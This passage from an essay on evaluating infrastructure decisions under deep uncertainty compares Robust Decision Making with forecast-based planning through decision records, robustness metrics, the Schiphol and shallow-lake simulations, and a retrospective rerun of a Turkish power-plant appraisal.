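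They should also write down the failure conditions and their thresholds, and how likely the board thought those conditions were. A board that refuses to give probabilities can record the refusal and the break-even figure it was willing to accept. Without either record, its members will tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

A flood example from Noel Cressie's *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* shows why the file must also include the values behind the decision. The head of Australia's insurance council had said that only 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and planning, and the rest to cleaning up. Cressie suggests that officials deciding whether to evacuate could therefore predict a river's crest with the 97th percentile of its probability distribution, a height the river should stay below 97 times in 100. An auditor who saw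 only the predictions would find them nearly always too high, but they would look competent if the file also explained that the officials considered predicting too low far worse than predicting too high.

Dissent also belongs in the file, even if it turned out to be wrong. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: after the event, a signal is "always crystal clear". After a drought, a memo that predicted it looks less damning if the file also contains four others that predicted floods, falling demand, cheap imported water and a collapse in the utility's credit.

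Even with a complete file, an assessor who already knows the result is open to hindsight bias. Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the result did little to reduce that bias. It would be safer to have outsiders assess the file before there is a result, or to remove the names and dates and give it to reviewers who won't recognize the case. Planners who expect an audit also have a reason to write a flattering file. Storing the original model runs and drafts with a third party would make that harder.

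### The objection that process standards are circular

Even with a complete file and no knowledge of the drought, the assessor needs a standard for judging the utility's reasoning, and that standard can favor one method by definition without showing which method leads to better choices. If good reasoning means considering many futures, RDM passes. If it means stating coherent probabilities (ones that fit together and add up to one) and then choosing the plan with the lowest average cost, forecast-based planning passes and analysts who decline to give probabilities fail.

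The two reservoir plans show how much depends on the standard. The costs are in millions, as before.

| Standard | Building now | Adaptive plan | Plan the assessor approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the best-estimate future | 310 | 350 | Building now |
| Average cost if the three futures are equally likely | 323 | 290 | Adaptive plan |
| Highest cost in any future | 360 | 460 | Building now |
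| Highest regret in any future | 240 | 100 | Adaptive plan |

Cressie prefers to weight losses by their probabilities. He rejects choosing by the highest loss because, he argues, it treats all possibilities as equally likely. That isn't quite right, since the second and third rows disagree. But his underlying objection, that a worst-case rule ignores evidence about how likely each future is, applies to highest regret as well as highest cost. It will persuade only those who think such evidence exists, and under deep uncertainty the parties may disagree about whether it does.

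Defenders of process standards can still point to faults that both schools recognize. A board has chosen badly if its plan costs more than an available alternative in every future, if it overlooked a study in its own files, or if its choice contradicts its stated goals. These tests avoid circularity because neither school can redefine good process to permit such faults. They can expose a bad decision but can't rank the two methods, because competent planners of either school will pass.

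A longer checklist might add clear goals, a wide range of options, the best available evidence, an open discussion of trade-offs and a hearing for the people affected. This list is less neutral than it sounds, because RDM is built around stakeholders and would score well on the last item almost automatically, while a forecaster would read "best available evidence" as a demand for probabilities. *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept*, a paper about health care, accepts that legitimate measures of decision quality differ, even on whether to measure at the time of the decision or after the outcome is known. "Formative" means that the items on the list make up the quality being measured, so anyone who changes the list changes what counts as a good decision. An assessor can honestly report the verdict under several lists, but each verdict still depends on the list used.

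Cressie goes further and calls for routinely evaluating both the decision and the criterion behind it after the fact. An evaluator can calculate the decision's average loss under the loss function that the planners should have used, rather than scoring the decision by what happened. Cressie notes that a decision based on the wrong loss function may still turn out to be quite good.

His own version keeps the probabilities, so it stays inside one school's standard. But an assessor can extend the idea and score each school's plan by the other's standard. Building now has a worst regret of 240 million, which its supporters would have to justify. The adaptive plan has the lower average cost whenever

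$$p_{\text{mild}} > \frac{1}{7} + \frac{3}{14}\,p_{\text{severe}}$$

If the severe future has a 20% chance, the mild one needs a chance of about 19% or more. The assessor can then ask whether the rainfall and population studies in the file made a chance that high believable. This partly avoids the circularity, because it replaces a dispute about method with a question about evidence. It fails if the parties can't agree whether the evidence puts the chance above or below that threshold.

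Testing each school against its own predictions is more neutral, because an outsider can check whether plans fail under the conditions that Robust Decision Making (RDM) identified, or how often a forecaster's ranges contain the actual result, without endorsing either method. But these checks require known outcomes, and a wasteful plan can still pass them.

The most direct reply would be to compare decisions people made with a method against those similar people made without it. Medical researchers have neglected this comparison too. According to Kaltoft (2013), most checks on decision aids for patients and doctors compared the aids with lists of criteria, and the empirical studies mostly measured outcomes such as acceptability and knowledge instead of whether people decided better with the aid than without it. Planners' reports that a method is useful, and their own ratings of it, also don't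 show whether it improved their decisions. Showing that requires a measure of "better" that neither school can define in its own favour, such as water delivered and money spent, and a setting where someone can observe both plans.

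## Comparing robust and forecast-based plans in simulated futures

An analyst can use a computer model to simulate both plans, including the one that was not carried out. The analyst builds a fast model of the airport, river or lake, writes each plan as a set of rules, runs both through the same ensemble of futures, and compares the two distributions of results.

In a simulated comparison, the rejected plan's results come from assumptions about how the world works. The comparison is only as reliable as those assumptions, so it matters what they were and who chose them.

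### Schiphol in 2,000 futures

Kwakkel and colleagues ran such an experiment on Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, as the planning equivalent of testing a drug on mice. KLM, the airport's main airline, flew 52% of its scheduled take-offs and landings. KLM had merged with Air France and might shift much of its traffic to Paris. The Dutch authorities were considering building a new runway, moving charter flights to the smaller airports at Lelystad and Eindhoven, and limiting slots, the permissions that airlines need to take off and land. The researchers built two thirty-year plans from these options.

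Under the master plan, the airport opens the runway in 2020 and shifts up to 70,000 movements a year to the smaller airports between 2015 and 2020, regardless of demand. Under the adaptive plan, the airport keeps the land reserved, prepares the two smaller airports and draws up plans for the runway, but builds nothing until a signpost reaches its trigger.

| Signpost | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
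| Movements per year | Above 450,000 | Start building the runway, which opens five years later |
| | Close to 510,000 | Move some flights to Lelystad and Eindhoven |
| | Above 510,000 | Reassess the whole plan |
| Area affected by noise | 20% larger than at the start | Limit slots |
| | 50% larger | Limit slots further |
| | 75% larger | Reassess the whole plan |
| | 20% smaller | Release more slots |
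| Use of the crosswind runway | Up by more than 10% | Start building the runway |

When a trigger called for a reassessment, the model recorded it and then completed the run as usual.

The researchers used a single model of the airport because they thought its internal workings were fairly well understood. They treated demand, the mix of long-haul and short-haul aircraft, population, air traffic control technology, engine technology and wind as uncertain external conditions. They drew 40 combinations of these conditions by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each range. They ran each plan 50 times in each combination, with a new random path for demand each time, for a total of 2,000 runs per plan. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

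| Result | Master plan | Adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Noise contour after thirty years (km²) | 2.4 to 44.2 | 6.7 to 37.8 |
| Largest noise contour in any year (km²) | 17.3 to 44.9 | 17.3 to 40.0 |
| Cumulative index of expected casualties on the ground | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Share of runway capacity in use after thirty years | 0.06 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Total unserved demand (flights) | 0 to 540,449 | 0 to 948,461 |

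The noise contour encloses the area where average noise exceeds a set level, with night flights weighted more heavily. At its worst, the adaptive plan left a final contour 14% smaller than the master plan's, but it also turned away 75% more flights. Both happened because the adaptive plan limits slots when noise spreads, so when demand is high, neighbours get less noise and airlines get fewer flights. Whether that is an improvement depends on the relative importance of quiet and flights, which the simulation can't determine.

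Unserved demand was close to zero in about 99% of cases, so the figure of 948,461 flights comes from an extreme future. In more ordinary futures, the adaptive plan left less runway capacity idle, but the master plan more often came close to the best result on noise, casualty risk and carbon monoxide emissions. Kwakkel and colleagues attribute this to the master plan sending flights to other airports even when demand is low. Those flights are just as loud at Lelystad and Eindhoven, which the model doesn't cover. The researchers expect the master plan's advantage to disappear in a model of all three airports, which is plausible, but they didn't build one.

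They conclude that adaptive planning "minimizes the downside risk without significantly reducing the upside potential" and that airports should seriously consider using it.

### What the Schiphol result depends on

Before presenting the results, the researchers say that a good adaptive plan should have a narrower range of outcomes than a master plan. But losing the best outcomes also narrows the range. The final noise contour varied by 41.8 square kilometres under the master plan and by 31.1 under the adaptive plan. About 40% of that 10.7 reduction came from losing the quietest results, since the minimum rose from 2.4 to 6.7. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, point out that measures based on variance have this flaw, because they treat good and bad departures from the average alike. A plan that produced a contour of 40 square kilometres in every future would have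 no range but would still be undesirable.

The researchers also combined five results into an overall score by rescaling each from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) and taking the length of the vector formed by the five numbers. On this score, the adaptive plan had fewer poor outcomes and slightly fewer very good ones. But this method favors lopsided results. With only two goals, a plan that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other has a length of 1, while a plan that scores 0.6 on both has a length of 0.85, although most people would probably prefer the second. The relative weight of a turned-away flight and a casualty on the ground also depends on how the results happened to be rescaled.

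The researchers describe each run as generating its own demand path, so the two plans may have faced different paths. If they did, part of the gap between their worst results would be due to chance. No one could calculate regret from such runs either, because regret compares plans in the same future.

A bigger weakness is that the simulated master plan never changes. A real airport that lost a third of its traffic in 2014 would be unlikely to start moving flights away in 2015 just to follow an old plan. Kwakkel and colleagues accept that this objection has some merit, but they think it shows only that more evidence is needed. They reply that real master plans change through renegotiation among the parties, which is often lengthy and which they did not model. They suggest simulating the parties or having people play their roles.

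That reply implies that the experiment only estimates the benefit of adapting compared with never adapting, whereas airport managers want to know whether triggers agreed in advance work better than changes improvised along the way. The simulation also makes the adaptive plan look easier to carry out than it would be. The modelled airport cuts slots once noise has spread by 20%, and the model leaves out obstacles such as a lawsuit from KLM or a minister's request for a delay. The researchers describe the institutional arrangements needed for adaptive plans as the main research challenge.

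The experiment also left out costs. The researchers reply that the adaptive plan would cost less if the runway proves unnecessary, and that the two plans would cost about the same if it is needed. This is reasonable for construction costs, but it leaves out what the airport would spend on preparing two other airports and on noise research, and what airlines would lose on the flights turned away. *Dynamic adaptive policies* (Yzer, Walker and colleagues, 2014) later compared an adaptive and a static policy for Schiphol by cost-benefit analysis and found that the adaptive policy did better. That supports the reply, although three of the paper's four authors also wrote the 2010 study, and the comparison was again with a static policy.

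The demand model matters most for the extreme futures. The researchers fitted three probability distributions to yearly growth figures for the world's 30 largest airports from 2000 to 2008. The log likelihood was −777.6 for the Cauchy distribution, which gives large surprises a substantial chance, and −779.8 for the lognormal, which has much thinner tails. This difference of 2.2 means the data were about nine times as probable under the Cauchy, close to the factor of 10 from a single drought in the reservoir example. The researchers called the difference small and chose the lognormal, because a Cauchy random walk has infinite variance and could make demand fall by more than 100%, which is impossible.

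Their objection to the Cauchy distribution is sound, but they could have kept its heavy tails and cut off the impossible values. A lognormal random walk fitted to those years would almost never halve demand within a year, as the pandemic did at many airports in 2020. It isn't obvious which plan heavier tails would favour, because a sudden boom would hurt the adaptive airport, which has to wait five years for its runway, and a collapse would leave the master-plan airport with a runway it didn't need.

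The researchers' list of uncertainties also omits KLM's possible departure, although they mention it as a threat and remark that airlines can change their networks overnight. In the simulation, demand can fall sharply only over a series of bad years, which gives a monitoring system time to respond.

The adaptive plan has a signpost for each main kind of trouble in the simulation. It monitors demand, wind and noise, and the generator varies demand, wind and the conditions that determine noise. This overlap is natural when the same people write the plan and the futures, but it means the experiment didn't test how the plan copes with something they hadn't thought of.

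The triggers are also a choice. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt write in *How robust is a robust policy?* that the way an adaptive policy is specified is a key determinant of its efficacy. If the Schiphol planners started the runway at 420,000 movements instead of 450,000, they would probably turn away fewer flights in a boom but build an unneeded runway more often. The 2010 experiment used one set of triggers, so it tests that plan more than adaptive planning in general.

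### Searching for robust plans on a lake

Analysts often compare methods on a much simpler problem, in which a town releases pollution into a shallow lake. Releasing more is good for farms and industry, but beyond a threshold the lake turns permanently murky. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, use this equation for the concentration of pollution $X$:

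$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + Y_t + \frac{X_t^q}{1+X_t^q} - bX_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the pollution the town releases in year $t$, $Y_t$ is a random natural inflow, and $b$ is the share of pollution the lake loses each year. The fraction is the pollution that the sediment returns to the water, at a rate that depends on $q$.

The threshold is the point at which the sediment returns more than the lake loses. If $q$ is 2 and nothing more flows in, it lies at

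$$X_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4b^2}}{2b}$$

The threshold is 0.54 in the reference future, where $b$ is 0.42, but only 0.21 if $b$ is 0.2. A lake that has reached 0.3 can therefore recover in the reference future once the town stops polluting, but not in the second future. If $b$ is 0.1 and the natural inflow has its reference average of 0.02, a lake that starts clean passes its threshold in the sixth year even if the town releases nothing.

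Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three ways of searching for good plans. The simplest search looks for the best trade-offs in the reference future alone. The multi-scenario search repeats this in four more futures where the first plans did badly. Robust optimization looks for plans that meet the town's targets in as many of 50 sampled futures as possible. The researchers then retested every plan in 10,000 futures. For each goal, they measured a plan's robustness as the share of futures in which it met the target.

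The table shows the results when the town had to fix every year's release in advance. A plan is "unbeaten" if no other plan is at least as robust on every goal and more robust on at least one. "Coverage" measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of plans achieves in the reference future, and higher is better.

| Search | Unbeaten plans in the retest | Coverage in the reference future | Model evaluations |
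|---|---|---|---|
| Reference future only | 1 of 90 | 0.283 | 500,000 |
| Five futures, one at a time | 25 of 291 | 0.268 | 2.5 million |
| Robust optimization over 50 futures | 7 of 7 | 0.053 | 15 million |

Robust optimization found only seven plans, but all of them survived the retest. In the reference future, their coverage was 81% lower than that of plans designed for that future. The gap was 34% when the town could adjust its releases every year by a rule, and 28% when it could do so every ten years. But in another future, under the ten-year rule, robust optimization had a coverage of 0.009, against 0.194 for the multi-scenario search. With fixed releases, robust optimization had the best coverage of all in one of the four added futures. Bartholomew and Kwakkel found that adaptive rules made plans more robust but did not clearly reduce the performance given up for robustness. They generally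 recommend the multi-scenario search as a compromise.

All of these searches are variants of RDM, so the study doesn't test RDM against forecasting. The search in a single reference future is closest to forecast-based planning, and 89 of its 90 plans were beaten in the retest when releases were fixed. But the retest scored plans by robustness, so a search that aimed for robustness would be expected to do well. The experiment's contribution is to measure the size of the trade-off, which nobody could have worked out from the definitions.

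The lake is also not much like a reservoir or an airport. Bartholomew and Kwakkel point out that real infrastructure can take years to build and that budgets limit when anyone can act. They ask for test problems that include such delays.

### When the decision rule changes the winner

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust and optimal strategies for managing a simulated lake. One strategy maximized expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, and another followed the precautionary principle. The others used three definitions of robustness: giving up some optimal performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, performing acceptably across many futures, and keeping options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal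 ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from.

By definition, no strategy does better on average than one that maximizes expected utility with the correct probabilities. In a simulation, a robust strategy can therefore do better only if the experimenter gives the optimizer the wrong probabilities or scores the strategies by something other than the average. A model of a lake provides no evidence about how wrong real planners' probabilities are. The result also depends on the available options, and this is easier to check. If the only choices are a huge dam and no dam, there may be no plan that gives up a little performance for a lot of protection.

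The choice of decision rule also affects climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds that moving from maximizing expected outcomes to avoiding regret favours faster emissions cuts, because doing too little has worse consequences than doing too much. This finding is useful to a government that has already decided to avoid regret, but it doesn't show that maximizing expected outcomes is a mistake.

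Analysts who agree to seek robustness can still disagree about which plan is more robust. McPhail and colleagues took sets of plans that earlier researchers had produced for three water systems and ranked them by different measures of robustness. The sets comprised 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 futures, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy in 28 futures, and 11 flood plans for the Waas, a hypothetical Dutch river, in 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, they counted how many pairs of plans fell in the same order under both. Two unrelated rankings would put about half the pairs in the same order.

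| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: flood damage | Waas: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst performance and worst regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst performance and average performance | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst performance and best performance | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Worst regret and shortfall below a plan's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

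On the Waas, the measures in the table mostly agreed, so the choice between them made little difference. In Adelaide, worst performance and worst regret agreed less than half the time, below the rate expected by chance. These two measures also favoured different plans in the reservoir example, and that disagreement was not just a result of the invented costs. For irrigation from Lake Como, ranking plans by how far each falls below its own median almost reversed the ranking by worst regret.

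Robustness measures tend to agree when one plan does better than another in nearly every future, and to disagree when each plan wins in some. People most need help choosing in the second case, but an analyst could then reach either answer by picking the measure after seeing the results. The analyst should therefore choose the measure beforehand and explain why. McPhail and colleagues suggest, for example, counting the futures that meet a target when a city must not run out of water, and using regret when the worry is overspending on unneeded pipes. Sangiorgio and Castelletti (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, describe choosing an appropriate measure as a continuing challenge in water management.

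### Fresh futures from the same generator

The lake plans came from searches in at most 50 futures, and Bartholomew and Kwakkel retested them in 10,000. Such a retest can reveal whether a plan did well only because it happened to suit the futures in the search. Something like this seems to have happened under the ten-year rule, where plans from robust optimization protected the lake less well in the retest than plans from the multi-scenario search. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the 50 futures had probably biased the robust optimization towards heavier pollution.

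With 10,000 random futures, the standard error of a plan's success rate is at most half a percentage point. But all 10,000 came from the same equation as the 50, with the same five uncertain quantities varying over the same ranges. The retest precisely measures how a plan performs in that collection of futures, and drawing a million more would only reduce the standard error. If the real lake loses 8% of its pollution a year, neither set includes that case, because the range for *b* starts at 10%.

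The boundaries of the ranges affect the scores even when the real value lies inside them. Suppose one plan succeeds whenever *b* is above 0.2, which happens in 71% of futures when *b* ranges from 0.1 to 0.45, as in the study. A second plan depends only on *q*, which ranges from 2 to 4.5, and succeeds whenever *q* is below 3.8, which happens in 72% of futures. The second plan is slightly more robust. If the analysts had started the range for *b* at 0.15, the first plan would succeed in 83% of futures and score well above the second, although neither the lake nor the plans would have changed. Futures in which the lake is lost whatever the town does also lower every plan's score, so a low score may reflect the ensemble more than the plan.

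A simulation can establish that a plan does what its designers intend, provided the futures are as they modelled them. Plans can fail even that test, and finding this out in a simulation costs less than finding it out at a real airport. The Schiphol runs showed that limiting noise could mean turning away nearly a million flights, which would be hard to see from the list of triggers. An adaptive plan's loss is also more informative than its win, because a win could come from the choice of futures, while designers would have trouble explaining away a loss in futures they had chosen themselves.

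In a stricter experiment, one team would write the plans, including a master plan that managers revise every few years, and another would generate the futures without seeing the plans' triggers. The second team could include events like KLM's departure and use a model with a different structure. If the same plan still performed best, it would be harder to attribute the result to one team's assumptions. But two teams who read the same research can overlook the same danger, and simulating more futures wouldn't reveal it.

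## Reconstructing what a rejected plan would have done

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on invented futures can take an old decision and work out how the rejected plan would have done in the future that actually followed. Rainfall, traffic and fuel prices then come from records, but the analyst still has to reconstruct the rejected plan and its results, and imagine planners who didn't know what was coming.

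### The procedure

Suppose the reservoir utility chose the adaptive plan in 1995 and a long drought followed. The table shows how an analyst could compare that plan with building the dam immediately.

| Step | For the reservoir | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a case and fix the date | The board's vote in 1995 | The analyst picks the case because of how it turned out |
| Admit only what people knew then | Reports, prices and forecasts from before the vote | Later knowledge affects the list of uncertainties or their ranges |
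| Rebuild the options | Dams, recycling and land purchases at 1995 prices | The analyst includes plans that nobody could have adopted |
| Let each method choose | One team plans from a forecast and another uses RDM | One team is weaker or has less information |
| Run both choices through the history that followed | Actual rain, growth and water prices | The model is wrong, or the other plan would have changed events |
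| Compare cost and regret | Total costs, including shortages | The analyst leaves out the cost of keeping options open |

The choice of cases can determine the result in advance. Suppose a country built 100 dams to a forecast and 10 of them turned out badly. An adaptive plan would have saved 30 million on each of those 10 and cost an extra 5 million on each of the other 90. An analyst who studies only the 10 notorious dams will find that adaptive planning would have saved money every time, but over all 100 it would have cost an extra 150 million. Analysts can avoid this by choosing cases with a rule that ignores results, such as every dam above a certain height that the country approved in the 1990s.

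Keeping later knowledge out is harder. The analyst can set aside every document dated after the vote but can't forget the drought, and hindsight bias will make it seem foreseeable to any competent board. Most histories contain some such surprise. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues calculate in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) that if 15 independent quantities each follow a normal distribution, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than two standard deviations from its average. An analyst who knows which one it was can give the adaptive plan the right signpost. It is safer to take the uncertainties from lists that people wrote at the time, or to give the file to a team that won't recognize the case. That team might even be a language model trained only on text from before the vote.

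Once both teams have chosen, the analyst needs to estimate what the rejected plan would have cost. The utility's books show that the adaptive plan cost 460 million. Suppose building at once would have cost 360 million, but a model estimates 330 million. Subtracting that estimate from the recorded cost gives a gap of 130 million, which is 30 million too large. If the model also underestimates the adaptive plan by 30 million, the analyst would do better to use the model for both plans, because 430 minus 330 gives the correct gap of 100 million.

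More generally, suppose the model's errors for the two plans average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. If the analyst uses the model only for the rejected plan, the error in the gap has variance $\sigma^2$. If the analyst uses it for both plans, the variance is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

which is smaller whenever $\rho$ is above one half. That is likely for two dams on the same river, but doubtful for a dam and a recycling programme.

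The historical record also depends partly on the plan the utility carried out. If people let their lawns die because water ran short, recorded demand will be lower than it would have been with a full reservoir. An analyst who uses that recorded demand to simulate the rejected dam may conclude that a smaller one would have been enough.

### Schiphol's 1995 plan

Schiphol looks like a natural case for this procedure. In 1995 the Dutch government adopted a plan for the airport's long-term development. According to Aviation Strategy's *Schiphol* (1999), it contained more than a hundred measures, including a fifth runway intended to take aircraft over less noise-sensitive areas rather than to add capacity. The planners took a forecast of passenger numbers for 2015 and divided it by the average number of passengers per aircraft to estimate the number of flights. *Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*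 (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) reports that the plan had a 20-year horizon but was obsolete by 1999 because demand grew so fast.

An analyst could take the adaptive plan that the same researchers simulated for a later period at Schiphol, write a 1995 version of it, and compare that version with the real plan.

The 1995 plan is famous because it failed. Kwakkel and colleagues cite it, along with the plans for three other airports, as evidence that master planning has been ineffective. The table's last column is a rough judgment of whether waiting for a trigger would have helped.

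| Airport | What happened | Would waiting have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Schiphol | Demand outgrew the plan within four years | Only if the triggers left enough time to build |
| Denver | The new airport handled fewer flights than the old one had | Probably |
| Montréal Mirabel | It opened in 1975 with a forecast of 40 million passengers by 2025, and closed to passengers in 2004 | Probably |
| Boston Logan | New regulations and local opposition delayed a runway from the early 1970s until 2006 | Probably not, since opponents would have had more time to organize |

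None of the four master plans worked, so these cases don't show how often an adaptive plan would have spent money on preparations nobody needed. They also don't all favor adaptive planning. Waiting for a trigger helps most when demand is lower than expected, but at Schiphol demand grew too fast. Kwakkel and colleagues note that a runway can take ten years or more to complete. At that pace, if Schiphol had reached its trigger in 1997, a new runway would have opened in 2007 at the earliest, eight years after the master plan became obsolete. Most of an adaptive plan's advantage would have had to come from faster measures, such as moving flights to other airports.

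RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) set out adaptive policymaking two years after the government adopted its plan, so planners in 1995 could have borrowed signposts from the US Army but couldn't have used this method. RAND also developed it for three Dutch ministries, as part of a project on the future of the country's aviation infrastructure, so Schiphol's difficulties may have helped shape it. If they did, success on this case would be weaker evidence for the method than success on a case that played no part in its development.

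The 1995 planners might not have been able to adopt an adaptive plan. Kwakkel and colleagues point out that the many parties to an airport decision have strong incentives to agree on a package deal, and may prefer a runway now to a promise of one if demand reaches a certain level. Later governments might also have ignored the triggers. A newly elected Dutch government, for example, cancelled the privatization of Schiphol in 2007. An analyst who assumes that everyone would have obeyed the triggers for twelve years would repeat a weakness of the researchers' simulation.

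An analyst would also have to define "obsolete" in measurable terms, such as flights turned away, people exposed to noise and money spent under each plan. Traffic records are not enough for this, because if limits in the 1995 plan held flights down, the records show only how many flights the airport allowed, not how many the airlines wanted to run. The plan's early failure is good evidence that its forecast was wrong, but it is little help in estimating how much better an adaptive plan would have done.

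### A Turkish power plant

Bonzanigo and Kalra (2014) reran an old World Bank appraisal with RDM in *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World*. The Bank had approved a project in 2006 to increase Turkey's electricity supply, mainly by rehabilitating an old power plant at Afsin Elbistan that burns lignite, a low-grade coal. The original appraisal estimated that the rehabilitated plant would produce electricity for 3.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.41 cents for a new gas plant, the next cheapest option. It also estimated an annual return of 25%, above the Bank's usual benchmark of 12%.

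The original analysts then varied some of their assumptions, and the return never fell below 14%. They concluded that the rehabilitated plant would be the cheapest option "under any scenario", although they hadn't tested the other options.

Bonzanigo and Kalra evaluated the same five main options in 500 futures, varying seven quantities at once. The table shows five of those quantities for the rehabilitated plant. The other two were the plant's lifetime and how much of its capacity it would use.

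| Quantity | Best estimate in 2006 | Values in the original tests | Range in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price of electricity (cents per kWh) | 5 | 4 and 4.5 | 4 to 10 |
| Price of lignite (dollars per ton) | 6.05 | 7.06 and 9.08 | 3 to 12 |
| Capital cost (millions of dollars) | 683 | 819 and 1,024.5 | 600 to 1,030 |
| Construction time (years) | 4 | Not tested | 2 to 6 |
| Discount rate | 10% | Not tested | 1% to 20% |

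Rehabilitation was the cheapest option in 269 of the 500 futures, and the gas plant was cheaper than rehabilitation in 153. In the remaining 78, one of the other three plants must have been the cheapest. Rehabilitation returned less than 12% in 99 futures, and the gas plant did in 128. Bonzanigo and Kalra then used a data-mining algorithm to find the failure conditions.

| Failure | Conditions | How often the failure occurred under these conditions | Share of all such failures explained |
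|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation costs more than gas | A ton of lignite costs more than 4.5% of the price of a thousand cubic metres of gas | 92 of 97 futures | 92 of 153 |
| Rehabilitation returns under 12% | Electricity below 5.9 cents and lignite above $6.30 | 73 of 92 | 73 of 99 |
| Gas plant returns under 12% | Electricity below 7.3 cents and gas above $220 | 100 of 125 | 100 of 128 |

After comparing these conditions with the evidence on prices, Bonzanigo and Kalra concluded that decision makers could still reasonably choose rehabilitation. Rehabilitation did well in a wide range of futures, and the government could keep lignite cheap by running the mine efficiently.

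The rerun showed that the claim about "any scenario" was wrong, and planners could have known this in 2006. The mine had charged $11.46 a ton in 2004, when it was producing far below capacity. That is 5.2% of the 2006 gas price of $220, above the 4.5% threshold. A forecast-based planner who tested both plants against the 2004 lignite price might also have noticed the error, but the original analysts hadn't done so.

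However, the case cannot show whether RDM leads to better choices, because both analyses supported the same plant. There is also no outcome to assess, because a legal dispute with a private company prevented the project from going ahead. The company had signed a contract in 1999 to operate the plant, and the dispute was already under way when the Bank designed the project. The original appraisal rated the risk of delay as moderate but left it out of the economic analysis. The rerun allowed for slower construction, but none of its 500 futures included the cancellation that occurred.

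This is less damaging to RDM than it looks. Bonzanigo and Kalra say they did not set out to prove the original decision right or wrong, and they kept mostly to the uncertainties in the original appraisal. Stakeholders in a full RDM process might have insisted on including the dispute, but nobody can find out now, because everyone who might take part knows that the dispute stopped the project.

The rerun also used later information. To judge whether rehabilitation was likely to miss the 12% benchmark, Bonzanigo and Kalra cite a minimum electricity price of 6.8 cents that the Turkish government guaranteed in 2009, and market prices of 10 to 11 cents that year. Both are safely above the 5.9-cent threshold. In 2006, however, the best estimate for electricity was 5 cents, below that threshold, and the best estimate for lignite was only 4% below the other threshold. A planner with only the 2006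 estimates would have had more reason to worry about rehabilitation. The gas plant would have looked no safer, since its best estimates were 5 cents for electricity and exactly $220 for gas. The planner might still have made the same choice between the two, but with much less confidence.

The researchers were stricter about carbon prices, which they left out because they were not a widespread concern at the time. A 2006 RDM team might well have included them, since the European Union had started trading carbon permits the year before. Careful analysts could disagree about whether to include them, and carbon prices strongly affect the choice between lignite and gas.

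The rerun also shows that a small modelling difference can turn a pass into a failure. Bonzanigo and Kalra rebuilt the original model with the same formulas but slightly different price series. The options kept their relative positions, but the return on rehabilitation fell below 12% when electricity sold for 4 cents or lignite cost $9 a ton. The original analysts had reported at least 14% in every test, including one with lignite at $9.08. Anyone comparing two planning methods therefore has to run both in the same model.

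The comparison would also need a stronger baseline. Bonzanigo and Kalra reviewed ten World Bank energy and transport projects and found that analysts often varied an input by only 20%, and usually only for the option they already preferred. All ten projects listed delay as a key risk, but only two included it in their economic analysis. A method that beats appraisals like these improves on common practice, but it might not beat a good forecaster, who could have put probability distributions on the same seven quantities and simulated every option. If all 500 futures were equally likely, rehabilitation would have a 54% chance of being cheapest, and the forecaster would probably choose it too. Bonzanigo and Kalra reject this reading of their results because they don't think anyone could defend the probabilities.

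### What a hindcast tests

The Turkish rerun depended on a model of what electricity from unbuilt plants would have cost. Energy researchers can check such models with a hindcast, starting them in a past year and comparing their results with what happened next. Many of these models calculate the cheapest mix of power plants that would meet demand. A researcher might start one in 1990, supply the actual fuel prices and demand, and see whether the resulting mix resembles the one the country built.

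Elder and colleagues report that retrospective analyses have found that energy models' projections differed significantly from what happened. Solar power was largely absent from those projections around 2000 but is now central to energy planning. They criticize people for treating the projections as if they could predict the future, but don't claim that modellers should have foreseen solar's growth.

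A hindcast tests the model, not the planners' choice of method. If a country built more coal plants than the least-cost mix contains, the model's cost assumptions may be wrong. But the government may also have wanted to protect mining jobs, or its planners may have made a sensible choice based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. A model given the actual fuel prices also has perfect foresight, which no forecaster or RDM team has. The difference between its solution and the real power system therefore doesn't measure how well anyone planned.

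Hindcasts can still help with a retrospective comparison because they show roughly how large the model's errors are. If a model regularly misestimates the cost of real power plants by 20%, it can't reliably rank two plans that differ by 5% in cost, unless its errors are nearly the same for both.

Elder and colleagues recommend using energy models as diagnostic tools, to find explanations that people can test elsewhere. In one of their invented examples, a model builds 20 to 50% more onshore wind when a policy offsets investors' risk. A modeller shouldn't predict the same increase in the real world. It is more defensible to claim that the policy lowers interest rates and so makes wind power more cost-effective. Researchers could check that claim against actual loans.

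This advice is useful for reconstructing rejected plans, because parts of the explanation may be easier to check than the total cost. Suppose an analyst claims that an adaptive utility would have saved money by never building its dam. If the plan's trigger was a certain level of demand, the analyst can check old water bills to see whether demand reached it, without a cost model. But an explanation isn't enough to choose between two plans when each has a real advantage. The utility needs numbers from a model to tell whether the saving on the dam was bigger than the cost of the shortages.

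### Why so few people look back

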